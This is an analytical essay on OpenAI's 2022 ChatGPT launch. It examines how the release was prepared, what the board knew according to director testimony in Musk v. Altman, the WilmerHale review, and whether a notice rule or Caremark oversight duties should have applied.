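The red-teamers got unwanted answers out of ChatGPT, but Agarwal said that GPT-3.5 produced all the same kinds. Since GPT-3.5 was already available to developers, he said, the risk of a research preview "felt fine". Schulman also compared ChatGPT with existing models. He was most concerned that it made things up, but he thought it should be ready to release if it was more accurate and safer than other available models.

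Schulman's test is a sensible way to check whether a new model lets any one person do something they couldn't do before, but it is a poor measure of total harm, which depends on both how often the model fails and how many conversations people have with it. If a new chatbot gives harmful answers half as often as the old one but people have a hundred times as many conversations with it, it passes the test easily and still produces fifty times as many harmful answers. Agarwal acknowledged something like this after the launch, when she told Heaven that ChatGPT's popularity had made many problems OpenAI already knew about critical.

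Leike's statement that external groups took part counts in OpenAI's favour, since the launch post mentioned no outside testers, but he didn't name the groups or say how long they had. Brockman told an audience at South by Southwest in March 2023 that beta testers had used the chatbot for months, according to IoT World Today's *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (2023). One aim was to avoid another Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for racist messages. Less reassuringly, Kim told The Verge that much of the system was ready when the two-week sprint began, but that nobody had tested its security vulnerabilities, so the team concentrated on red-teaming from then on. It seems that OpenAI watched people use the chatbot for months but had less than two weeks, including Thanksgiving, for most of the deliberate attacks.

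That would help explain why users got around the refusals within hours. Leike said the team knew before the release that such tricks were possible, and that it is very hard to anticipate the real safety problems before people start using a system.

Leike also said that "everybody at OpenAI" had tried to break the model. That can't be literally true if some of the safety staff missed the launch altogether, as *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* reported in a passage Willison (2023) quoted. The Atlantic article, by Hao and Charlie Warzel, counted those staff among many employees who weren't directly involved.

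Leike and Agarwal clearly knew about the release, so the safety staff who missed it must have worked elsewhere in the company. They may have been the people who dealt with abuse by users, in which case they had no warning of the launch, but the quoted passage doesn't identify them. It's also possible that some employees attacked a test version in November and didn't notice when it went public. Even in that case, OpenAI didn't require that everyone responsible for safety be told before a release.

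No one in these accounts mentions a formal review or the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint panel with Microsoft. This silence would be weak evidence by itself, since Heaven edited his interviews for length and the other accounts were mostly about the product. But OpenAI later said that GPT-4 was the first deployment eligible for the board's review, so the board very probably never examined ChatGPT. No one describes a separate reviewer who could have refused permission, either. At least one person, Schulman, both pushed for an early release and judged the test results to be a reason to go ahead.

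### What Microsoft knew

Microsoft had a direct interest in the timing because it was testing a chatbot for its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT's public release. The Decoder and Windows Central's *Recapping Microsoft's layered relationship with OpenAI* repeated this, and The Decoder added that the launch had caught Microsoft off guard.

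Ars Technica covered the same Journal article in *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn't ready*, of which HKCERT has a copy. It mentions Microsoft executives with "misgivings about the timing" and employees who complained that ChatGPT was drawing attention away from Bing. Other employees thought Microsoft could learn from ChatGPT before releasing its own chatbot. All of these articles rely on the Journal's anonymous sources, so they count as one piece of evidence.

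If Microsoft did have a few weeks' notice, as the Journal reported, it heard about the release before most of the people at OpenAI who had to get it ready, who had thirteen days. OpenAI may have told Microsoft as soon as its executives had decided, or the Journal may have used "a few weeks" loosely to mean about two. Either way, Microsoft had some warning, while several of the outside directors later said they had none. Microsoft was apparently only warned. A review by the Deployment Safety Board would have involved it in the decision itself, and it would then have had less reason to feel caught off guard.

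The court documents don't settle the matter. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of them, but the texts it quoted in which Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discuss ChatGPT begin in mid-January 2023. By then Nadella was asking when OpenAI would start charging for the chatbot and saying that sooner would be best. The exhibits were only a selection, filed to support Musk's case against both companies, and his lawyers had no particular reason to include a courtesy message about a release date.

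### Forecasts and actual numbers

Nearly everyone at OpenAI expected a small audience. The day before the launch, Brockman told staff to expect "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to Business Insider's summary of the New York Times article. The Verge reported that most employees guessed between 10,000 and 50,000 users in a company Slack poll. Someone suggested a million, and others replied that this was wildly optimistic. An employee told The Atlantic that the highest guess in a betting pool on first-week users was 100,000. OpenAI had reportedly prepared server capacity for about that many.

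The two stories about guesses conflict if they describe the same event, because the top guess in one is ten times the top guess in the other. They may describe separate events, or the suggestion of a million may have been a remark rather than a bet. Either way, ChatGPT gained a million users in its first five days, ten times the highest bet and at least twenty times what most people in the poll expected.

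The servers failed within hours because so many people in Japan were using ChatGPT. When Turley saw the numbers, he first thought the dashboard was broken. He recalled that OpenAI ran out of database connections and graphics processors, the chips that run the model. Brockman remembered that even the login system became a serious bottleneck. For a while, people who couldn't get in saw a short poem about the site being down.

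Estimates of ChatGPT's usage in its first two months vary widely. Two people with knowledge of the figures told Roose that it had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. GeekWire reports 100 million users within two months, and Gergely says it passed 100 million monthly users in January 2023. The best evidence is a private text Altman sent to Nadella around the end of that month. Altman wrote that OpenAI had six million daily users, as many as it could serve, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

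Altman's daily figure is close to Roose's, and he had no obvious reason to understate it to his biggest investor. An estimate based on website visits could have included people who found ChatGPT full, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Adding the 50 million people OpenAI turned away to Roose's 30 million gives 80 million, much nearer to the larger figure. This explanation is only a guess, but 30 million is the safer figure for people who had used ChatGPT by the beginning of February.

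OpenAI's low expectations seem to have been sincere, though they are also convenient, because nobody can fairly blame a company for failing to prepare for something it couldn't foresee. A company that secretly expected millions of users would hardly have launched with so few servers and so little spare staff time just before the winter break. Turley said that if he had known it would be a big deal, he would "certainly not" have wanted to ship it then. Fedus later insisted that "low-key research preview" had been a serious description, and Brockman wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4, according to another Business Insider article.

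Altman's view was slightly different. In a blog post quoted in Elektor's *ChatGPT Milestone*, he wrote that OpenAI had known it would reach a tipping point but "didn't know it would be this moment". Mayne recalled that Altman told the company's Christmas party, several weeks after ChatGPT's release, that the excitement would die down. Two people told Roose that Altman also asked Brockman that December to delete a tweet announcing two million users, because he thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth.

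## What the directors knew, according to their statements and testimony

Three of the nine directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI and knew that ChatGPT was coming. When former directors say that "the board" didn't know, they may therefore mean that none of the six outside directors knew, or only that nobody told the board as a whole, at a meeting or in a message to every member. The second claim is weaker, because it could be true even if Brockman had mentioned the chatbot to one or two outside directors in passing.

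Three of the outside directors, Toner, McCauley and Zilis, have said that the board had no advance notice of the launch, though only Toner seems to have described how she found out. All three gave evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, which was tried in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, almost three and a half years after the launch. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in February 2018, sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a business.

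### Toner's account

Toner had already made her claim in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. According to the South China Morning Post, she said the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter after the launch. Hetzner (2024) wrote in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

Jurors heard a fuller version on 6 May 2026, when the court played a video of Toner's deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial). According to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised that nobody had told her. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she said. But she took not being told as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company.

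Toner's mention of screenshots is plausible, because people were sharing their ChatGPT conversations within hours of the launch. If she remembers correctly, she learned about the release on Twitter when the public did, on 30 November at the earliest.

Toner has an interest in how people see Altman's treatment of the board, because she voted to dismiss him and lost her own seat as a result. Her memory may also be unreliable, since she first told the story in public eighteen months after the launch and gave her deposition in 2025. People are bad at remembering that something didn't happen, and a director could easily forget one line about a chatbot demo in a long update from management.

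Toner is very probably right that nobody warned her about the launch of ChatGPT. If she were wrong, OpenAI could easily prove it with a single email to the directors from November 2022. The company has had good reason to look for one since May 2024, but it doesn't seem to have produced any. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who later joined OpenAI's board, rejected Toner's and McCauley's claims about the company in general terms. They defended the ChatGPT launch as a research project, but didn't say that the earlier directors had known about it.

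### McCauley and Zilis

Jurors watched McCauley's recorded testimony on 7 May. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports, in its summary of her testimony, that Altman failed to inform the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly. That wording is the reporter's, and the article's direct quotes from McCauley are about oversight in general. She said the nonprofit board's job was to oversee the company underneath it, and that the directors had little confidence that the information they got let them make informed decisions. It isn't clear from the article whether she also described how she learned about ChatGPT.

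McCauley's account supports Toner's less than a second witness's normally would. Like Toner, she voted to dismiss Altman and lost her board seat. In 2024 the two co-wrote an article in The Economist, arguing from their experience at OpenAI that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves. They must have discussed these events many times, and people who do that can end up with a shared version of what happened.

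Zilis testified in person on 6 May. She said that the "entire board" had objected to the lack of communication about ChatGPT's release, and that this was the first concern about Altman she raised inside the company. Another concern was a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested.

Her conflict of interest is the most serious of the three. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) notes that she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Musk's side called her as a witness, and his lawyers also represented her. Her testimony also helped him, because evidence that management ignored the nonprofit's directors supports the argument that the nonprofit had lost control.

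OpenAI's lawyers also attacked Zilis's memory. Robertson and colleagues noticed that her answers often differed slightly from those in her deposition. Zilis said she had reviewed the documents many times since then and now recalled certain messages that she hadn't recalled at the deposition. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, answered sarcastically that her "long-lost memories have since been recovered".

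Still, Zilis had left the board before it fired Altman, and afterwards she sent him a kind text message saying that she had no idea what was going on. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Brockman testified that when some directors wanted Zilis off the board, he and Altman persuaded them that she could keep her work there separate from her relationship with Musk. So she probably didn't get her account from Toner and McCauley, which means it corroborates Toner's account better than McCauley's testimony does, despite Zilis's ties to Musk.

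### Whether the board objected before or after the launch

Zilis said the directors felt "extreme concern" at "that whole massive thing happening without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times shortened the quotation and introduced it as a sign of turmoil "as the company prepared for" the release. That wording implies that the directors protested before the launch. If so, they knew about it in advance, and Toner's account is wrong.

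The longer quotation suggests otherwise. Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be "massive" in November 2022, and Zilis was also complaining that the release had happened without anyone telling the board. If the entire board had complained before the release, Toner would have known about ChatGPT before she saw it on Twitter, though a single director might conceivably have heard about it indirectly and protested in advance that nobody had officially told the board.

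AIChief's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman*, which preserves another item from The Verge's live coverage, adds that the lack of discussion came up in a board meeting. Zilis gave no date for the meeting in any of these reports, but it very probably took place after the launch and must have taken place before she resigned in 2023. Altman testified that she resigned shortly before Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, according to Lopatto (2026).

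"Entire board" can't be literally true, since the board included Altman and Brockman, who had helped bring about what it was protesting. "Extreme" is also hard to reconcile with Toner's lack of surprise, though a director who was unconcerned by screenshots in November could well have been angry a few weeks later, when ChatGPT had millions of users. No other director seems to have described this protest publicly. Minutes of the meeting would show when it happened and how strongly people felt, but none have been released.

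### The other directors

D'Angelo, Hoffman and Hurd don't appear to have said publicly whether they knew about the launch. D'Angelo's account would be the most valuable, because he voted to dismiss Altman but stayed on the board after Altman returned, so he has less reason than most to favour either side. Hoffman may have heard about the launch through Microsoft, where he was also a director. Microsoft reportedly had a few weeks' notice, but its managers are unlikely to have told their board about a partner's free demo.

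| Director | Public evidence about advance knowledge | Interest in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Knew, and announced the launch | Defendant in Musk's lawsuit |
| Brockman | Knew, and worked with the product team | Defendant in Musk's lawsuit |
| Sutskever | Knew, and tested the model the night before | Voted to dismiss Altman, then backed his return; still had a financial interest in OpenAI in 2025 |
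| Toner | Says she found out on Twitter | Voted to dismiss Altman and lost her seat |
| McCauley | Says Altman did not inform the board (in a reporter's paraphrase) | Voted to dismiss Altman and lost her seat |
| Zilis | Says there was no communication with the board | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with Musk |
| D'Angelo | No known statement | Voted to dismiss Altman but kept his seat |
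| Hoffman | No known statement | Early investor through a charitable foundation; also on Microsoft's board |
| Hurd | No known statement | None known |

It also matters whether Brockman or Sutskever told anyone else on the board. Brockman testified on 4 and 5 May, but KTVU reported no testimony from him on this. He chaired the board and was on the team that built ChatGPT, so he was as well placed as Altman to tell the other directors. Toner and Zilis both fault Altman for not telling the board. A chief executive usually keeps the board informed, but a chairman normally helps decide what the board hears about, and on the available evidence Brockman didn't mention ChatGPT either.

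In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that by the time of the dismissal he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He therefore already had serious doubts about Altman around the time of the launch, and it seems unlikely that he would have helped Altman hide the launch. Yet there is no sign that he told the outside directors about it. The most likely explanation is that none of the three executives thought the board needed to hear about a free demo built on an older model.

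### Withholding information and lying

On the podcast, Toner accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board". In the reported accounts, Toner, McCauley and Zilis said that Altman told the directors nothing about the release. None of them said that he told the directors no release was planned, or that he gave a false answer to a question about one. Their accounts of the launch therefore support, at most, the accusation of withholding information, although people who retell the story often don't distinguish between the three accusations.

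Even "withholding" may be too strong, since the word normally implies that Altman deliberately hid the release from the directors. He may simply not have thought of telling them, out of carelessness or because he didn't take the board very seriously. His critics would be right to worry in either case.

There is some evidence that leaving the board uninformed was a choice. If The Wall Street Journal was right that OpenAI warned Microsoft, someone considered who outside the company should know. But Microsoft had a practical reason to care about the date, because of its Bing chatbot. The low forecasts and Sutskever's apparent silence fit carelessness better. So does Toner's conclusion that Altman wasn't motivated to help the board do its job, since she was accusing him of indifference more than concealment.

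The accusations of falsehood concern matters other than the ChatGPT launch. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported Murati's testimony that Altman once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review. TechCrunch reported that Altman lied to one director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed from the board. Those claims could be true even if the ChatGPT launch involved only an innocent oversight.

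### The launch and the dismissal of Altman

On 16 November 2023, nearly a year after the launch, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document removing Altman as chief executive, according to The Verge (2026). The board announced his removal the next day. Its public explanation was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The explanation gave no examples and didn't mention ChatGPT.

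Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had all left by then, which brought the board down to six. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. Toner testified that the process began when he approached her with serious concerns. At the request of the remaining outside directors, he then put together a 52-page memo, in which most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. (Murati nevertheless wanted Altman to stay, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification.)

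Sutskever's memo deserves some caution as evidence because he admitted in the deposition that he had relied on Murati for several of its claims without checking them with the people involved. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. But Toner's complaint about ChatGPT doesn't depend on the memo, since she knew first-hand how she had learned about the launch.

Toner said under oath that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" and not on any one event. As The Verge summarised it, the pattern included deceit, resistance to the board's oversight, manipulation of its processes and management problems. The ChatGPT launch was one example among several:

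- Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, and Toner said he had kept this from the board.
- McCauley described concern among the directors about other possible conflicts of interest that Altman had not disclosed.
- Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it.
- Toner co-wrote a paper, published in October 2023, that was kinder to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

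The directors were already seriously discussing dismissing Altman when the dispute over the paper arose, and Hetzner presented it as the point when the conflict reached a crisis. The lack of notice about ChatGPT was a much older grievance. The outside directors had six of the nine votes in December 2022, enough to reprimand Altman or order management to report future releases. There's no public record that they did either, which makes it harder to believe that their concern at the time was extreme.

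Toner said that Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident, and that it took the four directors years to stop believing him. This is quite plausible, and a forgotten email about a research preview would have been one of the easier incidents to explain away. But her account also means that the launch can't have been much of a reason for the dismissal on its own, and that it mattered mainly in hindsight, once the directors had other reasons to distrust Altman.

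The dismissal lasted five days. More than 740 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever, who had changed his mind, signed it too. Altman returned on 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed on and was joined by Taylor and Summers.

### The WilmerHale review

The agreement that brought Altman back also provided for an investigation. Taylor and Summers supervised it and hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people, including Toner and McCauley, and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion when they dismissed him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

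WilmerHale also found that the decision hadn't come from concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. That list doesn't include statements to the directors, so the finding doesn't reject Toner's main complaint, which was about what Altman told them.

None of the published findings covers whether anyone told the board about ChatGPT. A breakdown in trust is consistent with both Toner's account and Altman's.

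WilmerHale's other findings are not public. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that those responsible for the review "kept it out of writing". He said the firm gave its findings in oral briefings, and the public got only a press release of about 800 words. WilmerHale's earlier investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which both collapsed after accounting scandals, produced published reports hundreds of pages long.

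Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had received one of the briefings. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow that this was a lie, although Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed. Zilis said at the trial that her greatest concern about the affair was the firm's apparent failure to tell the public what had really happened.

The missing report matters here because the law firm had 30,000 documents from inside OpenAI and could probably have quickly established whether anyone had written to the directors about ChatGPT in November 2022. The firm may have done so and shared the answer in a briefing. If so, nobody who heard it has told the public.

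### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and insisted that it was all miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He said he had not been trying to deceive the directors and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, listed four witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, who had accused Altman under oath of dishonesty. Altman said he disagreed with them.

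Altman had more at stake than any other witness. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* noted that Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles and undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. Altman was also describing his own intentions, which nobody else can check.

Altman's testimony doesn't really contradict Toner's on ChatGPT. He could have failed to tell the board about the release without meaning to deceive it. Neither The Mendocino Voice nor KTVU reported that he claimed to have told the outside directors, or that anyone asked him. The two sides disagree sharply about why Altman kept the board poorly informed and how often he did it, but three former directors have said that the board had no notice of the launch, and apparently nobody has testified that it did.

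On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. He had accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and plaintiffs have two to three years to bring such claims. The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own and dismissed Musk's claims the same day. Musk said he would appeal.

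The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it didn't have to decide whether his accusations were true. Even if he had sued in time, the jury could have decided what the founders owed to a charity and its donors without working out who told whom about ChatGPT in November 2022. The jurors didn't say whether they believed Toner, McCauley, Zilis or Altman.

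## Whether the board should have been told in advance

No known rule in November 2022 required OpenAI's management to tell the nonprofit board about a release in advance, so Altman probably broke no rule by not doing so. The dispute is about what a sensible chief executive would have told the directors anyway, and whether the directors should have made such a rule.

### The reply by Taylor and Summers

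Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, published the best-known defence in The Economist on 30 May 2024. They were answering Toner and McCauley's article in the same magazine and Toner's comments elsewhere. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) covered the reply mainly as a rejection of the claim that safety concerns had required Altman's dismissal.

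Responding to allegations by former board members, OpenAI's board wrote that the company had released ChatGPT as a "research project" to learn how useful its models were in conversation, Business Insider reported. The board added that GPT-3.5, the model underneath, had "already been available for more than eight months". It also argued that nobody could have foreseen ChatGPT's commercial success, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*.

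Taylor and Summers don't seem to have used some facts that strengthen the defence. No former director is known to have complained about not hearing of text-davinci-003, the similar model that OpenAI had released two days earlier. ChatGPT was hardly a bigger step in ability, and almost nobody at OpenAI expected a large audience. A chief executive with about three hours a week of the outside directors' attention had good reason to use it for the much stronger GPT-4.

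Releasing the weaker model first was also fairly cautious. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz said that testing GPT-4 for OpenAI that autumn had left him worried about how poorly the company controlled the model. He saw the launch of ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 as "a major positive update" because OpenAI was trying out its safety training on a weaker model.

This argument is reasonable, but its premises are weaker than they look. The GPT-3.5 family had been available for eight months, but the version trained for dialogue was new, and OpenAI had never before given anyone with an account free access to a language model of this kind. Marcus made this objection in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, responding to an anonymous post on X that relied on the same premise. He wrote that the earlier release was a back-end tool for programmers,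 while ChatGPT was a consumer product that typed out its answers word by word and so gave a false impression of being human. He cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought companies should be liable for using AI to make counterfeit people.

The objection holds without Dennett's worry. Programmers who build on a model can test it and add their own checks, whereas most of ChatGPT's first users just read the answers. This wider access led to the flood of wrong answers on Stack Overflow, after eight months of use by developers had produced nothing like it.

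The term "research project" describes OpenAI's purpose but not how many people the research would affect. OpenAI could have studied conversations with a few thousand invited users, as it had done with early DALL-E 2 users. Instead, it opened ChatGPT to the public, and a director might have wanted to hear about that choice.

Marcus also complained that Taylor and Summers were answering an accusation about safety when Toner had made one about candour. I think he is right, since a launch can be safe and still be something the chief executive should mention to the board. Taylor and Summers did write that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact with the company. But that is weak evidence about 2022, because any chief executive who had just lost his job over a lack of candour would take care to be candid with the next board.

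### Foresight, hindsight and the cost of an email

It's only fair to judge Altman by what he could have known on 29 November 2022. If ChatGPT had attracted only 20,000 users and quietly closed in January, his silence would deserve the same judgement, because he would have had the same information the day before the launch. But hardly anyone would call it a scandal, and Toner probably wouldn't have chosen it as an example. Much of the complaint's force therefore comes from hindsight.

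Still, the low forecasts are a weaker excuse for not telling the board than they seem, because a large part of an oversight board's job is to consider unlikely outcomes much bigger than the best guess. Suppose a manager had thought there was a 98% chance of 30,000 users and a 2% chance of a million (these numbers are invented). The average is 0.98 × 30,000 + 0.02 × 1,000,000, or about 49,000 users. That still sounds like a small demo, but the unlikely case accounts for about 40% of the average. Somebody in the company Slack did suggest a million, and OpenAI had set no limit that would have kept the audience near the forecast.

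Telling the directors would also have taken little of their time. Reading twenty notices a year, at ten minutes each, would have taken a director three hours and twenty minutes, about 2% of the roughly 150 hours a year that each outside director gave the nonprofit. Confidentiality is a slightly better reason for not telling them, particularly with Hoffman on Microsoft's board, but OpenAI reportedly gave Microsoft advance notice.

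Toner's side can add that the nonprofit existed to serve the public. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that wrote about the dismissal, quoted the OpenAI Charter's statement that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". If so, a system's first release to the public is an odd thing to leave out of a report to the directors. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (8 May 2026).

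The jury heard a stricter view from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said that a nonprofit's board oversees its officers but doesn't manage the organisation, and that it was unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information. He had charged $1,500 an hour and estimated his pay so far at $300,000 to $375,000. He based his opinions on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, and the reported testimony doesn't include an opinion on the ChatGPT launch. Complete information also can't include every software update, because a board that hears about all of them is effectively managing the company.

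### One omission or a pattern

Toner offered the launch as one example of a pattern, and a pattern can be good evidence even when each incident has an innocent explanation. Suppose a conscientious chief executive would forget to tell the board about such a release 25% of the time, while one who didn't care about the board would leave it out 75% of the time. One omission would then triple the odds that the chief executive doesn't care, and three independent omissions would multiply those odds by 27.

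The directors chose their examples from several years of dealings with Altman, and nobody has published a list of what he did report. If he told them about fifty releases and missed three, he would look much more like the conscientious executive. The other incidents in Toner's pattern, such as his ownership of the startup fund, were also quite different, so they can't simply be counted as further examples of the same behavior.

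After Toner's podcast interview, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said he thought a company should tell its board about new products, even research previews, and that failing to do so was a serious lapse in process. But given how little anyone expected from ChatGPT, he didn't consider the lapse a big deal in isolation. He was more concerned with the pattern it was part of, and thought Altman's alleged lies to other directors about Toner were far worse.

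It seems about right to call not telling the board in advance a "process failure", but the term suggests that OpenAI had a process for telling the board about releases and didn't follow it. As far as anyone outside knows, it had no such process, and the directors were partly responsible for that.

One commenter in an online discussion of the interview argued that whether the board should have been told depends on what it usually discussed. Leaving out ChatGPT would be striking if management consulted the directors about things as trivial as a coffee machine, but much less so if they met once a year to check that OpenAI was solvent. The omission would be worse still if a director had asked about upcoming products and management hadn't mentioned the chatbot.

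OpenAI hasn't released the board minutes that would settle this. The two available clues both concern more advanced models. Some weeks before the launch, Labenz spoke to a director who had already seen a demonstration of GPT-4. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relayed Ronan Farrow's account that in late 2022 Altman told the board a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. So the directors heard about models before release at least sometimes, and a public chatbot wouldn't have been out of place on their agenda. The clues also suggest a mundane reason for not telling the board about ChatGPT, which is that management briefed it on the model management considered important.

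### Two notice rules

A notice rule, which states the releases that management must report to the board beforehand, would have spared everyone this argument about judgement. Whether it would have covered ChatGPT depends on what triggers it. Two simple versions, both invented here, give opposite results:

- **Forecast rule:** management must tell the board about any release that it expects to reach at least a million users.
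- **Access rule:** management must tell the board before it opens a type of model to the general public that only developers or selected testers could use before.

Under the forecast rule, OpenAI would not have had to tell the board about ChatGPT in advance. The threshold was one million users, and in late November even the highest bet in the staff betting pool was 100,000. By the time ChatGPT passed a million users, the directors could have read about it in the news.

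Lowering the threshold helps only if OpenAI lowers it a long way or pays attention to its most optimistic employees:

| Threshold for notice | Using a typical guess of 30,000 | Using the top bet of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 users | No notice | No notice |
| 100,000 users | No notice | Notice, just barely |
| 10,000 users | Notice | Notice |

A threshold of 10,000 would work, but it would also cover a great many minor features. A worse problem with any version of the forecast rule is that the people who want to launch also supply the forecast. They could avoid the rule by deliberately forecasting too low, but an honest underestimate, like the one OpenAI's staff made for ChatGPT, would have the same effect.

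The access rule doesn't require anyone to make a forecast. The decision to offer a GPT-3.5 model to anyone with an account would have triggered a notice to the board about thirteen days before the launch. The directors would also have been notified in September, when OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2, but not about text-davinci-003, because it went to the same developers as its predecessors. Two notices in three months would not have been much of a burden.

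A careful board could have thought of this rule in 2022, without knowing how the launch would turn out. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 in stages, and it already treated the size and type of audience as a safety question.

The access rule also has a gap, because OpenAI could replace the model in a public chatbot with a far more capable one without widening access. A board would need a second trigger, based on capability, like the thresholds that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed for their Deployment Safety Board.

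A requirement to give the board one week's notice would have fitted the actual schedule, but a thirty-day requirement would have pushed the launch back to about 17 December. Management would then have had to ask for an exception or give up the deadline.

### What the directors owed

OpenAI's directors could have written either rule themselves, since a board can tell its chief executive what to report. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) stresses that the law makes the board responsible for the conduct of the business, with the chief executive acting as its delegate.

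In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, directors also have a legal duty to keep themselves informed about certain risks. The duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company. Directors breach it if they completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or set one up and then knowingly ignore it.

The best-known recent application is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, in which a stockholder sued the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries after a deadly outbreak of listeria, a foodborne infection. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the claim to go ahead because the alleged facts supported an inference that the board had no system at all for monitoring food safety, which the court called "mission critical" for a company that makes food. *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on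 Corporate Governance, 2022) reprints the court's statement that a board must make a good-faith effort to set up reasonable monitoring and reporting of the company's "central compliance risks". The court decided only that the lawsuit could continue and didn't find the directors liable.

The judges' reasoning about food safety may also apply to AI safety. OpenAI existed to make advanced AI turn out well for humanity, and it's hard to think of anything more critical to that mission than the release of its models. The duty probably applies to nonprofits too. Foley & Lardner noted that Delaware's corporation statute covers them in largely the same way, and that in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) the state's Supreme Court used standards from for-profit cases to assess the duties of nonprofit directors. The court added that people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable goals.

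Even so, a claim against OpenAI's directors over the launch would very probably fail. *Marchand* was about compliance, and Blue Bell was subject to food safety laws. *Boards of Directors on Notice with Recent Caremark Decisions* describes a later case against a drug company's directors, in which the court asked for more rigorous oversight where outside regulations govern a company's mission-critical operations. In November 2022 the United States had no law specifically about releasing a chatbot. McLaughlin and McGovern (2020) pointed out that *Marchand* left open which risks count as mission critical. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) still describes the doctrine as important but among the least clearly explained in corporate law.

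Courts also require a severe failure. Open Casebook's *Marchand v. Barnhill* explains that directors are liable for failing to act only if they acted in bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough. The National Law Review lists facts that have persuaded judges, such as a board that had no committee for a critical area and rarely discussed it at meetings, often for years. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*, the few claims that survived in recent years generally followed an extreme event, usually one in which people had died or fallen ill, although courts have extended the doctrine to cybersecurity and sexual harassment at work. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeated the courts' traditional description of *Caremark* as "possibly the most difficult theory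 in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

The old board could cite its own complaints in its defence. Toner said on the podcast that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. If he did, they were getting reports on safety, and a board that gets inaccurate reports hasn't completely failed to set up reporting. A nonprofit also has no stockholders to sue its directors, so the job usually falls to a state attorney general, and none is known to have brought such a case.

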